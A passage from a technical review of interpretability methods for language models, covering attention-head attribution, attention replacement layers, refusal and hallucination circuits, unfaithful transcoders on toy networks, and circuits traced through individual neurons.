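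The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs for every combination of query and key position. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 such combinations, or about 200 million pairs per head.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

An analyst can avoid most of this work by examining only the heads that carry an important edge. An edge in a standard attribution graph does not show which heads these are, and it sums over too many routes to separate. If ten attention layers with 12 heads each lie between the features, then at each layer the signal can pass through any one of the heads or skip the layer. This gives 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, before counting the different token positions it could pass through.

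Kamath and colleagues therefore place features at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer. The contribution of head h, which they call its head loading, is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O,h W_V,h v_s) × A_h

where s is the source feature, t is the target feature, and A_h is the head's attention weight between their positions. The researchers pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and then list the feature pairs that contribute most to those heads' scores.

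The drawback is that these graphs replace transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, so effects through an MLP layer are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that put features on the attention layers' outputs, but reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer and error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the attention scores depend on

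For the World War II question, a fairly small collection of heads carries the information about option B. Their scores depend on the "correct answer" features on the key side. The query-side bias makes these heads favour correct answers in any context, and features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthen the effect. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B. In two further experiments, they also injected those features at A or C. They report that the results support the mechanism.

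This confirms much of the earlier conjecture. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of World War II in the question. But error nodes hide the inputs from other positions, so the graph still does not fully show how the model recognises the year.

The "Sally" example involves two sets of heads. At the first "Sally", heads attend to the preceding word because query-side "first name" features match key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads copy over the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

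They had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads compensate. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many edits. Freezing attention can therefore make a small set of heads look more important than it is in the normal model.

Several matches can also contribute to one score. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", one match is between "Mary" and the token after the earlier "Mary", and another is between two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little, so the two matches seem to add separately to the head's score for "Sue".

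In another case, Haiku is given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" and answers "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show what caused the reversal. A limited set of attention heads carries these edges, and the heads' attention scores depend partly on "opposite" features on the query side. When those features were suppressed, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead.

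The most surprising case is a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When the question says "yellow", heads they call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" and activate a "plausible properties" feature. When it says "red", discordance heads attend to the same word and activate a "discordant statements" feature.

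The difference between the two answers depends on which heads carry the features at "banana", and the features themselves do not clearly explain it. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and the pair "banana" and "red" does the reverse. In the "yellow" prompt, suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one in only these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

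The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In the correct equation, features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 match the "5". Haiku apparently checks this answer without first calculating the sum, so checking and calculating may involve different mechanisms.

### One head on many kinds of text

These labels describe what a head does on one prompt. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the answer-selection head from the multiple-choice example on a wide range of text. None of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question. In text that classifies sentiment and in two-speaker dialogue, the head also attends to content that earlier layers have marked as relevant, and copies it.

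The features involved differ from one kind of text to another. To check whether the head treats them alike, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. The closest matches also indicate relevant content, even though they are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they haven't described it precisely enough to test on every example.

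A few examples can be misleading, even for a simpler head. One such head attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and QK attribution gives a sensible explanation each time. But when the researchers tried other years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The individual attributions had not shown this limit. The researchers also found that the head does unrelated tasks, such as linking the parts of long words and attending from one line break to another.

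### Replacing the attention layers

QK attribution explains the original attention heads, but one head can perform several tasks, and several heads can share a task. Researchers call this attention superposition. An attention replacement layer is meant to separate these tasks, much as a transcoder is meant to separate the functions of MLP neurons.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes an early attempt at Anthropic to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team could not solve the training problems. They then built multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves between positions through its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Restricting each feature to one head required two to four times as many active features for the same error, which is evidence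 of attention superposition. These transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns.

The team also tried training matched features, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature, to avoid the huge number of feature pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the contribution, and adding more features did not help. The simplest version could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of features active.

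A group led from Fudan University had more success with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. As He, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, each Lorsa head reads a single direction from the residual stream and writes a single direction back. At each token, only the most active heads contribute. The replacement is much larger than the original layer:

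| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

For the sum 36 + 62 in Llama 3.1 8B, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

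He et al. compared Lorsa heads with features from autoencoders trained on attention outputs in Pythia-160M. In 24 comparisons of automated interpretability scores, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads.

Lorsa is better at explaining what information moves than why it moves. To limit parameters, it shares query and key weights across groups of 64 or 128 heads, so the attention patterns within a group are not independent. Most heads are also inactive. In early attempts, the researchers could not find Lorsa heads that work together across layers to form an attention pattern, as the heads in the "Sally" example do.

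Lorsa heads can still serve as nodes in an attribution graph. The Fudan team combined them with transcoders, so interpretable parts replace both the attention and the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and showed one for the Dallas prompt. For each attention node, the interface lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

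Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead simplified the model itself. They continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on every attention connection between two token positions. This left 0.22% of the connections active and raised the prediction loss from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then built ten attribution graphs for this model and ten for the original. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. The calculation for each of its graphs took minutes instead of hours.

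For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model account for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. But this explanation applies to the retrained sparse model, and the original may compute the answer differently.

Two other approaches split attention scores without a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare queries and keys that share a chosen property with ones that do not, and use the difference to find the directions that encode it. The explanation is compact, but researchers have to choose the property in advance. In small test models, the properties also mixed together when a head had too few dimensions for all of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides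 the model's weights into components and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of these components.

### A sport for Michael Batkin

Better explanations of attention do not help when the deciding feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues invented the name Michael Batkin and asked Haiku to answer in one word which sport he plays. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

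The refusal depends on the prompt's format. When Haiku was given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". A guess makes sense there because such a sentence in the training data would normally end with a sport. Later training teaches the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a stronger path promotes a refusal. This path runs through "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant says it lacks information or questions a user's premise. They seem to be on by default, since their inputs include features that respond to almost any conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name occurs, strengthen the "can't answer" features further.

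When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive or much weaker. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the features that lead to a refusal. The path from Jordan to basketball explains which sport the model names, but the inhibition is needed to explain why it answers instead of refusing.

The following invented numbers show how the second step can disappear from a graph:

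| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an assistant | 5 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar name | 3 | 0 |
| Known entity or answer | 0 | −7 |
| Total input | 8 | −2 |
| Activation | 8 | 0 |

The feature has an activation of zero in the Jordan prompt, so it has no effect on the logits and the graph omits it. Its inputs still add up to −2, so researchers can add the feature to the graph and trace what inhibits it, if they already know which one to add.

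### Turning the refusal on and off

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Both results fit the proposed circuit.

Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal. As in other experiments, the interventions had to be strong, which suggests that the researchers have found only part of the mechanism.

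Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. The attribution graphs add a possible explanation of how the features have this effect.

### When a familiar name is not enough

The circuit suggests one way hallucinations, or made-up answers, could arise. A name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal even if the model does not know the fact in question. For example, when the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it declined to name a paper.

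None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active for Batson, and activating them made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse.

The refusal alone is weak evidence about the cause of the mistake. If these features normally hold back a default refusal, suppressing them should make a refusal more likely even when the model knows the answer, as it did to some extent with Jordan. The contrast between Karpathy and Batson is more informative, because the features were already active, before any intervention, on the prompt where the model made up an answer. But this is one pair of names, and the experiment does not show how many hallucinations have this cause.

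### Searching for silent features

On any prompt, nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive because they are unrelated to the text. This makes it hard to find the few that would have been active if something had not suppressed them.

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing prompts that differ in the respect that matters. For example, the same question can be asked about Batkin, an unknown name, and Jordan, a famous one. The list of features active for at least one of the names is short, and the "can't answer" features stand out because their activation changes between the two prompts. The researchers can then trace the inputs to these features in the prompt where they are off.

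This works only if researchers can guess which contrast matters. A feature that is suppressed in both prompts stays hidden. Having to guess also removes part of the appeal of attribution graphs, which otherwise let researchers explore a computation without a hypothesis.

A more automatic search could remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features turn on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest this as a way to find features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the invented Jordan example, removing the inhibition raises the input from −2 to 5, so the search would find the "can't answer" feature. But if two features each contributed −7, the total would be −9, and removing either one would still leave it at −2. The search would then miss the "can't answer" feature unless it also tried removing both together, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly.

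## Small networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can compare an attribution graph with a correct one for a small network whose algorithm they chose, but not for Haiku, because nobody knows exactly how it answers a multiple-choice question. Two such small networks show that a transcoder can match a network's outputs and still misrepresent how the network computes them.

Olah explains mechanistic faithfulness with the example of sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list does not show which one was used. Olah distinguishes an unfaithful transcoder, whose account is false, from one that is merely complicated. If a transcoder describes a circle of numbers with hundreds of separate features, its account is tedious to read but can still be true.

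A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has limited freedom to depart from the layer's algorithm, because its output must match the layer's after only one nonlinear step. Similarly, Olah notes that two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every operation are probably running the same algorithm. But his toy network shows that a transcoder can still get the algorithm wrong, even for a single layer.

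### A transcoder that memorizes one input

The network takes a list of numbers x and returns the absolute value of each, yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), as in the earlier two-neuron example.

Each entry of x has a fixed chance of being nonzero, and nonzero entries are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the right features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each entry. Olah used the tanh penalty because the plain L1 penalty led to duplicate features.

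He then changed the training data and left the network alone. In 5% of the examples, x was now always the same point:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The network does nothing special with p. The transcoder, however, learned an additional feature that adds the following to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. Since p·x is the sum of the first three entries, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and writes (1, 1, 1), which is the correct output. It is almost always inactive on other inputs. If each entry is nonzero 10% of the time, the first three add up to more than 2 in about one of 48,000 random inputs.

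Sparsity favors the memorizing feature because the correct solution needs three active features on p, while the memorizing feature needs only itself. Each repeated example therefore uses two fewer active features. This works only if the three ordinary features stay off when the input is p, and Olah found that they had rotated to do so. For example, the feature for positive values of x₁ could read x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ instead of x₁. This is zero on p and still equals x₁ whenever x₂ and x₃ are zero. It is wrong when several of the three entries are nonzero, but that rarely happens with sparse inputs.

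To measure memorization, Olah compared how well a feature's output on p lines up with p as a whole and with each of the three entries separately:

m = ReLU(y_f(p)·p̂ − max_j y_f(p)·e_j)

Here y_f(p) is the feature's output on p, p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and e_j is the direction of entry j. A feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while one that outputs only to the first entry scores zero. When Olah varied the share of repeated examples and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorization depended on the product of the two, so both are necessary for memorization.

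All transcoders for language models train under some form of sparsity pressure, and web text is full of repeated passages. Language models also memorize some of these passages, and a transcoder feature that memorizes one of them then describes the model faithfully. An analyst cannot tell from the graph whether the model has memorized the text too or only the transcoder has.

### Matching Jacobians

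The memorizing feature gives the right output on p, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the memorization. But the feature behaves differently from the true network when x changes slightly. Changing x₁ changes only y₁ in the true network, but it changes all three of the feature's outputs because the feature responds to the sum of the three entries. On the input (0.9, 1, 1), the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), while the feature writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

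The layer's Jacobian records these responses. At p, the part for the first three entries is as follows, assuming that the memorizing feature is the only one active:

| Output | True network: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah added a second penalty to the training loss, the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians:

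‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In the example this is 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Computing whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive in a language model. For GPT-2 small, each would have 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, for every token in every layer. Olah therefore multiplied both Jacobians by a random vector v, which takes little computation, and penalised the difference between the results:

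‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

The average of this over many random vectors is proportional to the full penalty. For example, if the entries of v are randomly +1 or −1, the result here is 12 for a quarter of the vectors and 4 for the rest, so the average is again 6.

With this penalty, the memorizing feature disappeared. The ordinary features for the three repeated entries were still slightly rotated, so the transcoder came close to the true solution but did not reach it.

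Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to put low confidence in its claims. One problem he describes with Jacobian matching is that a transcoder could get around an L1 penalty by learning features with very large weights and an offset that keeps them barely active. These features would change the Jacobian a great deal but add little to the penalty. The tanh penalty discourages this.

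A perfect match may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, activating it also makes the layer sensitive to other concepts that those neurons help to represent. Olah expects one large component in the Jacobian for the active concept and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that reproduced the small ones would be modelling a side effect of how the layer stores its features.

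In large models, the Jacobians of ordinary transcoders match poorly enough to be a concern. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match in the 18-layer model seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 the match comes mostly from features that resemble single neurons.

### Two steps that become one

Unlike a PLT, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has early features that can write the output of a later layer without using anything the layers in between have computed. In the Copenhagen graph, a single feature replaced a chain of features that all meant roughly the same thing. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues asked what happens when the steps in the chain differ.

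They set the weights of a small network by hand. It has two MLP layers, no attention, and four inputs, a to d, which are each +1 or −1. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

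i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the network has no superposition.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained PLTs for comparison. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. With enough sparsity pressure, though, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, for which the answer is true:

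| Layer | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First | Computes e = 1 and h = 1 from the inputs | One feature recognises this combination of inputs and writes e = 1 and h = 1 |
| Second | Adds e and h, subtracts 1, and writes i = 1 | No feature is active. The first-layer feature writes i = 1 with its other decoder vector |

The CLT represented the network as a lookup table that uses eight features. Four represent the four input combinations that make the expression true. The other four activate when a pair is equal and cancel the output that the first four would otherwise produce. When the expression is false, two or three features are active at once, and their contributions to i cancel out.

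The PLTs recovered the true structure. Their second-layer feature takes input only from e, f, g and h, and it is active only when the answer is true.

The difference matters when a researcher intervenes on h. If they set h to 0 between the two layers, the original network computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and its answer changes to false. The CLT's account has no path from h to the answer, so an analyst who relied on it would expect the answer to stay true.

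Merging layers is sometimes correct. A network could compute many separate ANDs with neurons spread across all its layers, each reading only the original inputs and writing to a part of the residual stream that no other neuron reads. Its layers would then work in parallel, like one large layer, and could be accurately described as a single step. To test whether layers work in parallel, Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between them. The cut leaves the result unchanged if they do, but not in the XOR network.

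### Why an extra decoder costs little

The CLT could have learned the same second-layer feature as the PLTs. It learned a lookup table instead because using another decoder vector adds less to the sparsity penalty than activating another feature.

With Ameisen and colleagues' tanh penalty, an active feature costs tanh(c × decoder length × activation). If a feature has two decoder vectors of length 1, the joined vector has a length of √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2. If c times the activation is 1, the costs are as follows:

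| Solution | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | tanh(1) | 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to two layers | tanh(√2) | 0.89 |
| Two features that write to one layer each | 2 × tanh(1) | 1.52 |

The extra decoder vector adds 0.13 to the penalty, and the extra feature adds 0.76. The gap widens in deeper models. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the penalty for a feature that writes to all 12 layers can't exceed 1, because tanh levels off there, while 12 separate features would add 9.1. TopK training limits only the number of active features, so it adds no penalty for extra decoder vectors.

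The penalty applies only to active features, so a lookup table with 1,024 entries is penalized no more than one with four if the same number are active at a time. The dictionary must still have room for all the entries. An extension of the XOR network to ten pairs of inputs would need 21 neurons, two for each pair and one for the final AND, but a table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. CLTs for language models have millions of features, so they have room for many shortcuts, though certainly not for every combination of inputs. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may not be feasible in larger problems, and that a CLT might then have to learn the real steps.

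### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs move computation into early layers, features there should be active more often than later ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs' active features were spread fairly evenly across layers, even though the PLT layers were also trained together. GPT-2's activations themselves therefore do not explain the CLT's imbalance.

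*Cross-Layer TopK* offers partial support from its CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which can distribute its active features freely over the layers. In layers 5 to 27, the number of active features in a layer correlated strongly (0.85) with how hard the layer was to reconstruct. The first layers broke this pattern. Layer 3, for example, is easy to reconstruct but got 13.8 features, nearly as many as layer 16, which got the most at 14.4. Most of the last layers got few features, although they are not especially easy to reconstruct, and features from earlier layers help reconstruct their outputs. But the middle layers received most of the features, so the extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer is not a general rule.

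Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using one public CLT and one public set of PLTs. The prompts were memorized texts, sentences they wrote and random sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive edges that lead directly to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew steadily with depth with the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

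This is weak evidence of skipped steps. When a CLT correctly replaces a chain of repeated features with one early feature, that feature also gets direct edges to the output, and this would move the total in the same direction. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different research groups, which could explain part of the difference.

### The word "sell" in the MIT license

A more specific comparison comes from the MIT license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. This short legal notice, attached to much open-source software, allows users to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Lange and colleagues traced how the model predicts "sell" in that phrase.

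In the PLT graph, two groups of late features are active at the word "or". One promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. Together they give "sell" a probability of nearly 100%. The graph suggests that the model uses general grammar to make this prediction, and that memorization adds a correction.

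The CLT graph contains a feature that promotes "sell" and one that fires at every comma in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from first- and second-layer features that identify single tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. According to this graph, the model recites the license from memory.

To test whether the present-tense features were specific to the license, the researchers had a language model write 20 other texts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the texts with lists and in none of the others. Steering the features negatively made Gemma continue the license with "selling" instead of "sell". In a license the researchers made up, the same change made forms such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

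These experiments show that the features influence verb forms in the original model, on both memorized and new text, so the CLT graph leaves out something that can affect the answer. They do not show how much the model normally relies on it to complete the real license, where reciting from memory might be enough. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph could be accurate for this text and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the PLTs.

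The license is also the kind of repeated passage that led Olah's transcoder to memorize. If copies of it are common in the training text, the CLT may have learned its own shortcut for them, regardless of what Gemma does. Lange's observation that CLTs fail on memorized sequences does not fit this explanation well, because those sequences ought to be the easiest for them. Lange has no explanation for the failure yet.

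The abstract of the ICML 2026 version makes the same claims about the toy network and the penalty, still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary, and adds no new result.

The known neurons of *Sparse Transformer* would allow a test on natural language. Comparing a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the true vectors could reveal a step skipped between layers, which the single-layer comparison cannot.

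### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

One reader thought the XOR experiment would be more convincing if Lange and colleagues showed inputs on which the CLT gives a wrong answer. To this reader, faithfulness matters only to the extent that a wrong circuit leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Inputs with values other than +1 and −1 would be an easy test. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network computes e = 2 and so i = 1, although c and d are equal. The CLT could not have learned this behavior from the 16 training inputs.

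Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also behave like the original on other data, but he considers faithfulness the stronger requirement. For example, two models could multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole XOR expression, and asked whether a CLT that does so is really unfaithful. Lange answered that it is, even if its reconstruction is perfect, because the original network takes two steps and a CLT's purpose is to reveal how the original solved the task. The same reader thought the CLT in the license example had merely missed a feature. Lange replied that the example was meant to show this, since the sparsity penalty rewards a CLT for missing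 features in the middle layers.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, but it matters in practice when someone intervenes on a model. Two multiplication methods with identical outputs respond differently if someone changes a number partway through the calculation. Anyone who uses a graph to decide which feature to suppress needs it to show the right steps, even if the outputs match on every input.

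### Attempts to remove the incentive

The most direct remedy that Lange and colleagues suggest is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of the length of the single vector formed by joining them. A feature that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1 would then count as 4 instead of 2, the same as four separate features.

They had not trained a CLT this way, but a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models reported little effect on how active features were distributed over the layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, and with it the range of activations, which made it harder to choose the constant c inside the tanh. The reader suggested that an additional penalty on decoder length might help. The remaining tanh may partly explain the small effect. It levels off at 1 however long the decoder vectors are, so one feature that writes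 to many layers is still penalized less than several features.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT has decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers. Limiting each feature to five layers reduces that to 390, so training would also take much less compute. Steps inside the five-layer window could still merge. Lange and colleagues also consider rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons in their layer, which would address the problem more directly than a limit on distance. Forcing all layers to have similar numbers of active features seems riskier, because it could create meaningless features in layers that do little on a given text.

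Until one of these changes works, they recommend comparing the CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt. A particularly strong warning sign is a layer whose neurons clearly affect the output but which has no active CLT features.

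## Graphs built from neurons

Olah's memorizing feature and the merged XOR steps both appeared because researchers had trained a substitute for the MLP layers. A graph whose nodes are the model's own neurons needs no substitute, so it takes no extra training. It also has no error nodes, because the neurons add up to the exact output of their layer. Researchers moved away from neurons because many are polysemantic, but experiments from 2026 suggest that moving away from them was partly a mistake, at least for a model's later layers.

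In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder matched the model's next token more often than a baseline that kept only the more strongly active neurons. This shows that a model performs badly without its weakly active neurons, but an analyst could still trace a prediction through the full set of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues expected graphs made of neurons to give useful insights.

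### A different attribution rule

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Two changes made these circuits about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

The first was to use the activations of individual MLP neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons, but nothing similar applies to the entries of the output. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

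The second change was the attribution rule. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs, which took ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), a form of layerwise relevance propagation that needs only one. Like an ordinary attribution graph, it freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators. It also has to deal with the nonlinearity inside each neuron, which a transcoder would have replaced. In Llama's gated MLP layers, a neuron's activation is

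a = g × σ(g) × u

where g and u are two linear readings of the residual stream, called the gate and up projections, and σ is the sigmoid function. RelP freezes σ(g) at its value on the prompt. That leaves a product of g and u, which is still not linear.

RelP scores an input by multiplying its value by the gradient. Suppose σ(g) is frozen at 0.9, g is 2 and u is 3, so the activation is 2 × 0.9 × 3 = 5.4. The score of g is 2 × (0.9 × 3) = 5.4, and the score of u is 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 5.4. They sum to 10.8, twice the activation, and every further gated layer on a path would double the total again. RelP therefore halves the gradient at the product in each gated layer, so g and u get 2.7 each and their scores sum to the activation.

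This divides the credit evenly, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing an input. Setting g to zero would remove all 5.4, not 2.7. In a transcoder graph, the edges into a feature are exact for that feature's input. A neuron graph loses this exactness but has no error nodes.

### Verbs, capitals and sums

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", or with "has" if the subject is "secretary". They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 to evaluate them.

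They scored each circuit on faithfulness and completeness. For faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the logit difference remained. For completeness, they set the circuit itself to its average activation and measured the same thing. Completeness means something different when scoring attribution graphs. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both scores, in a model with 458,752 neurons at each token position. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had still needed to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

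RelP also gave better edges. A graph built from the 1,000 most important neurons reached a faithfulness above 80% with about a tenth of the possible edges. Counting only direct effects worked better than also counting effects that pass through other neurons.

These results compare neurons with autoencoders, so they do not show that neurons match transcoders. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow test. Arora and colleagues tried a harder one on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, again asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Claude 3.5 Haiku's features. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

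Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of the capital for most of the 50 questions in the dataset. The correspondence with Haiku is striking, but it is based on 9% of the neurons in the graph, and people had selected those neurons for being readable.

The addition experiment used 10,000 sums to look for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. This dependence was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Each of the ten digits had at least one neuron that separated its sums from the others with an AUC of 0.9 or better. A control search for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3 or 7, which should be useless in base-10 addition, found none.

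Automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years in texts about US presidents. *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, reports that the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A short excerpt around a neuron's strongest activations can therefore leave out what caused them, which is a reason for caution about neuron labels in general.

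### A missing Vermont

Patel and colleagues made a more direct comparison between neurons and transcoders. They ran their automatic labelling method on both kinds of graph for the same 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B:

| Per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Placed in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Many of the neurons apparently represented no clear concept. In the example about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a "Vermont" supernode but the neuron graph does not, so an analyst using the neuron graph would miss that intermediate step.

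The percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. Patel and colleagues kept 150 neurons per graph so that the numbers placed in supernodes would be similar, and keeping fewer would probably have raised the percentage of neurons placed in them. The pipeline also groups units by their descriptions, which disadvantages neurons whose descriptions miss their roles, as in the addition example. Even so, a reader of the neuron graph has to sort through about 116 unexplained nodes, compared with 18 in the transcoder graph.

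### Transcoder features that copy neurons
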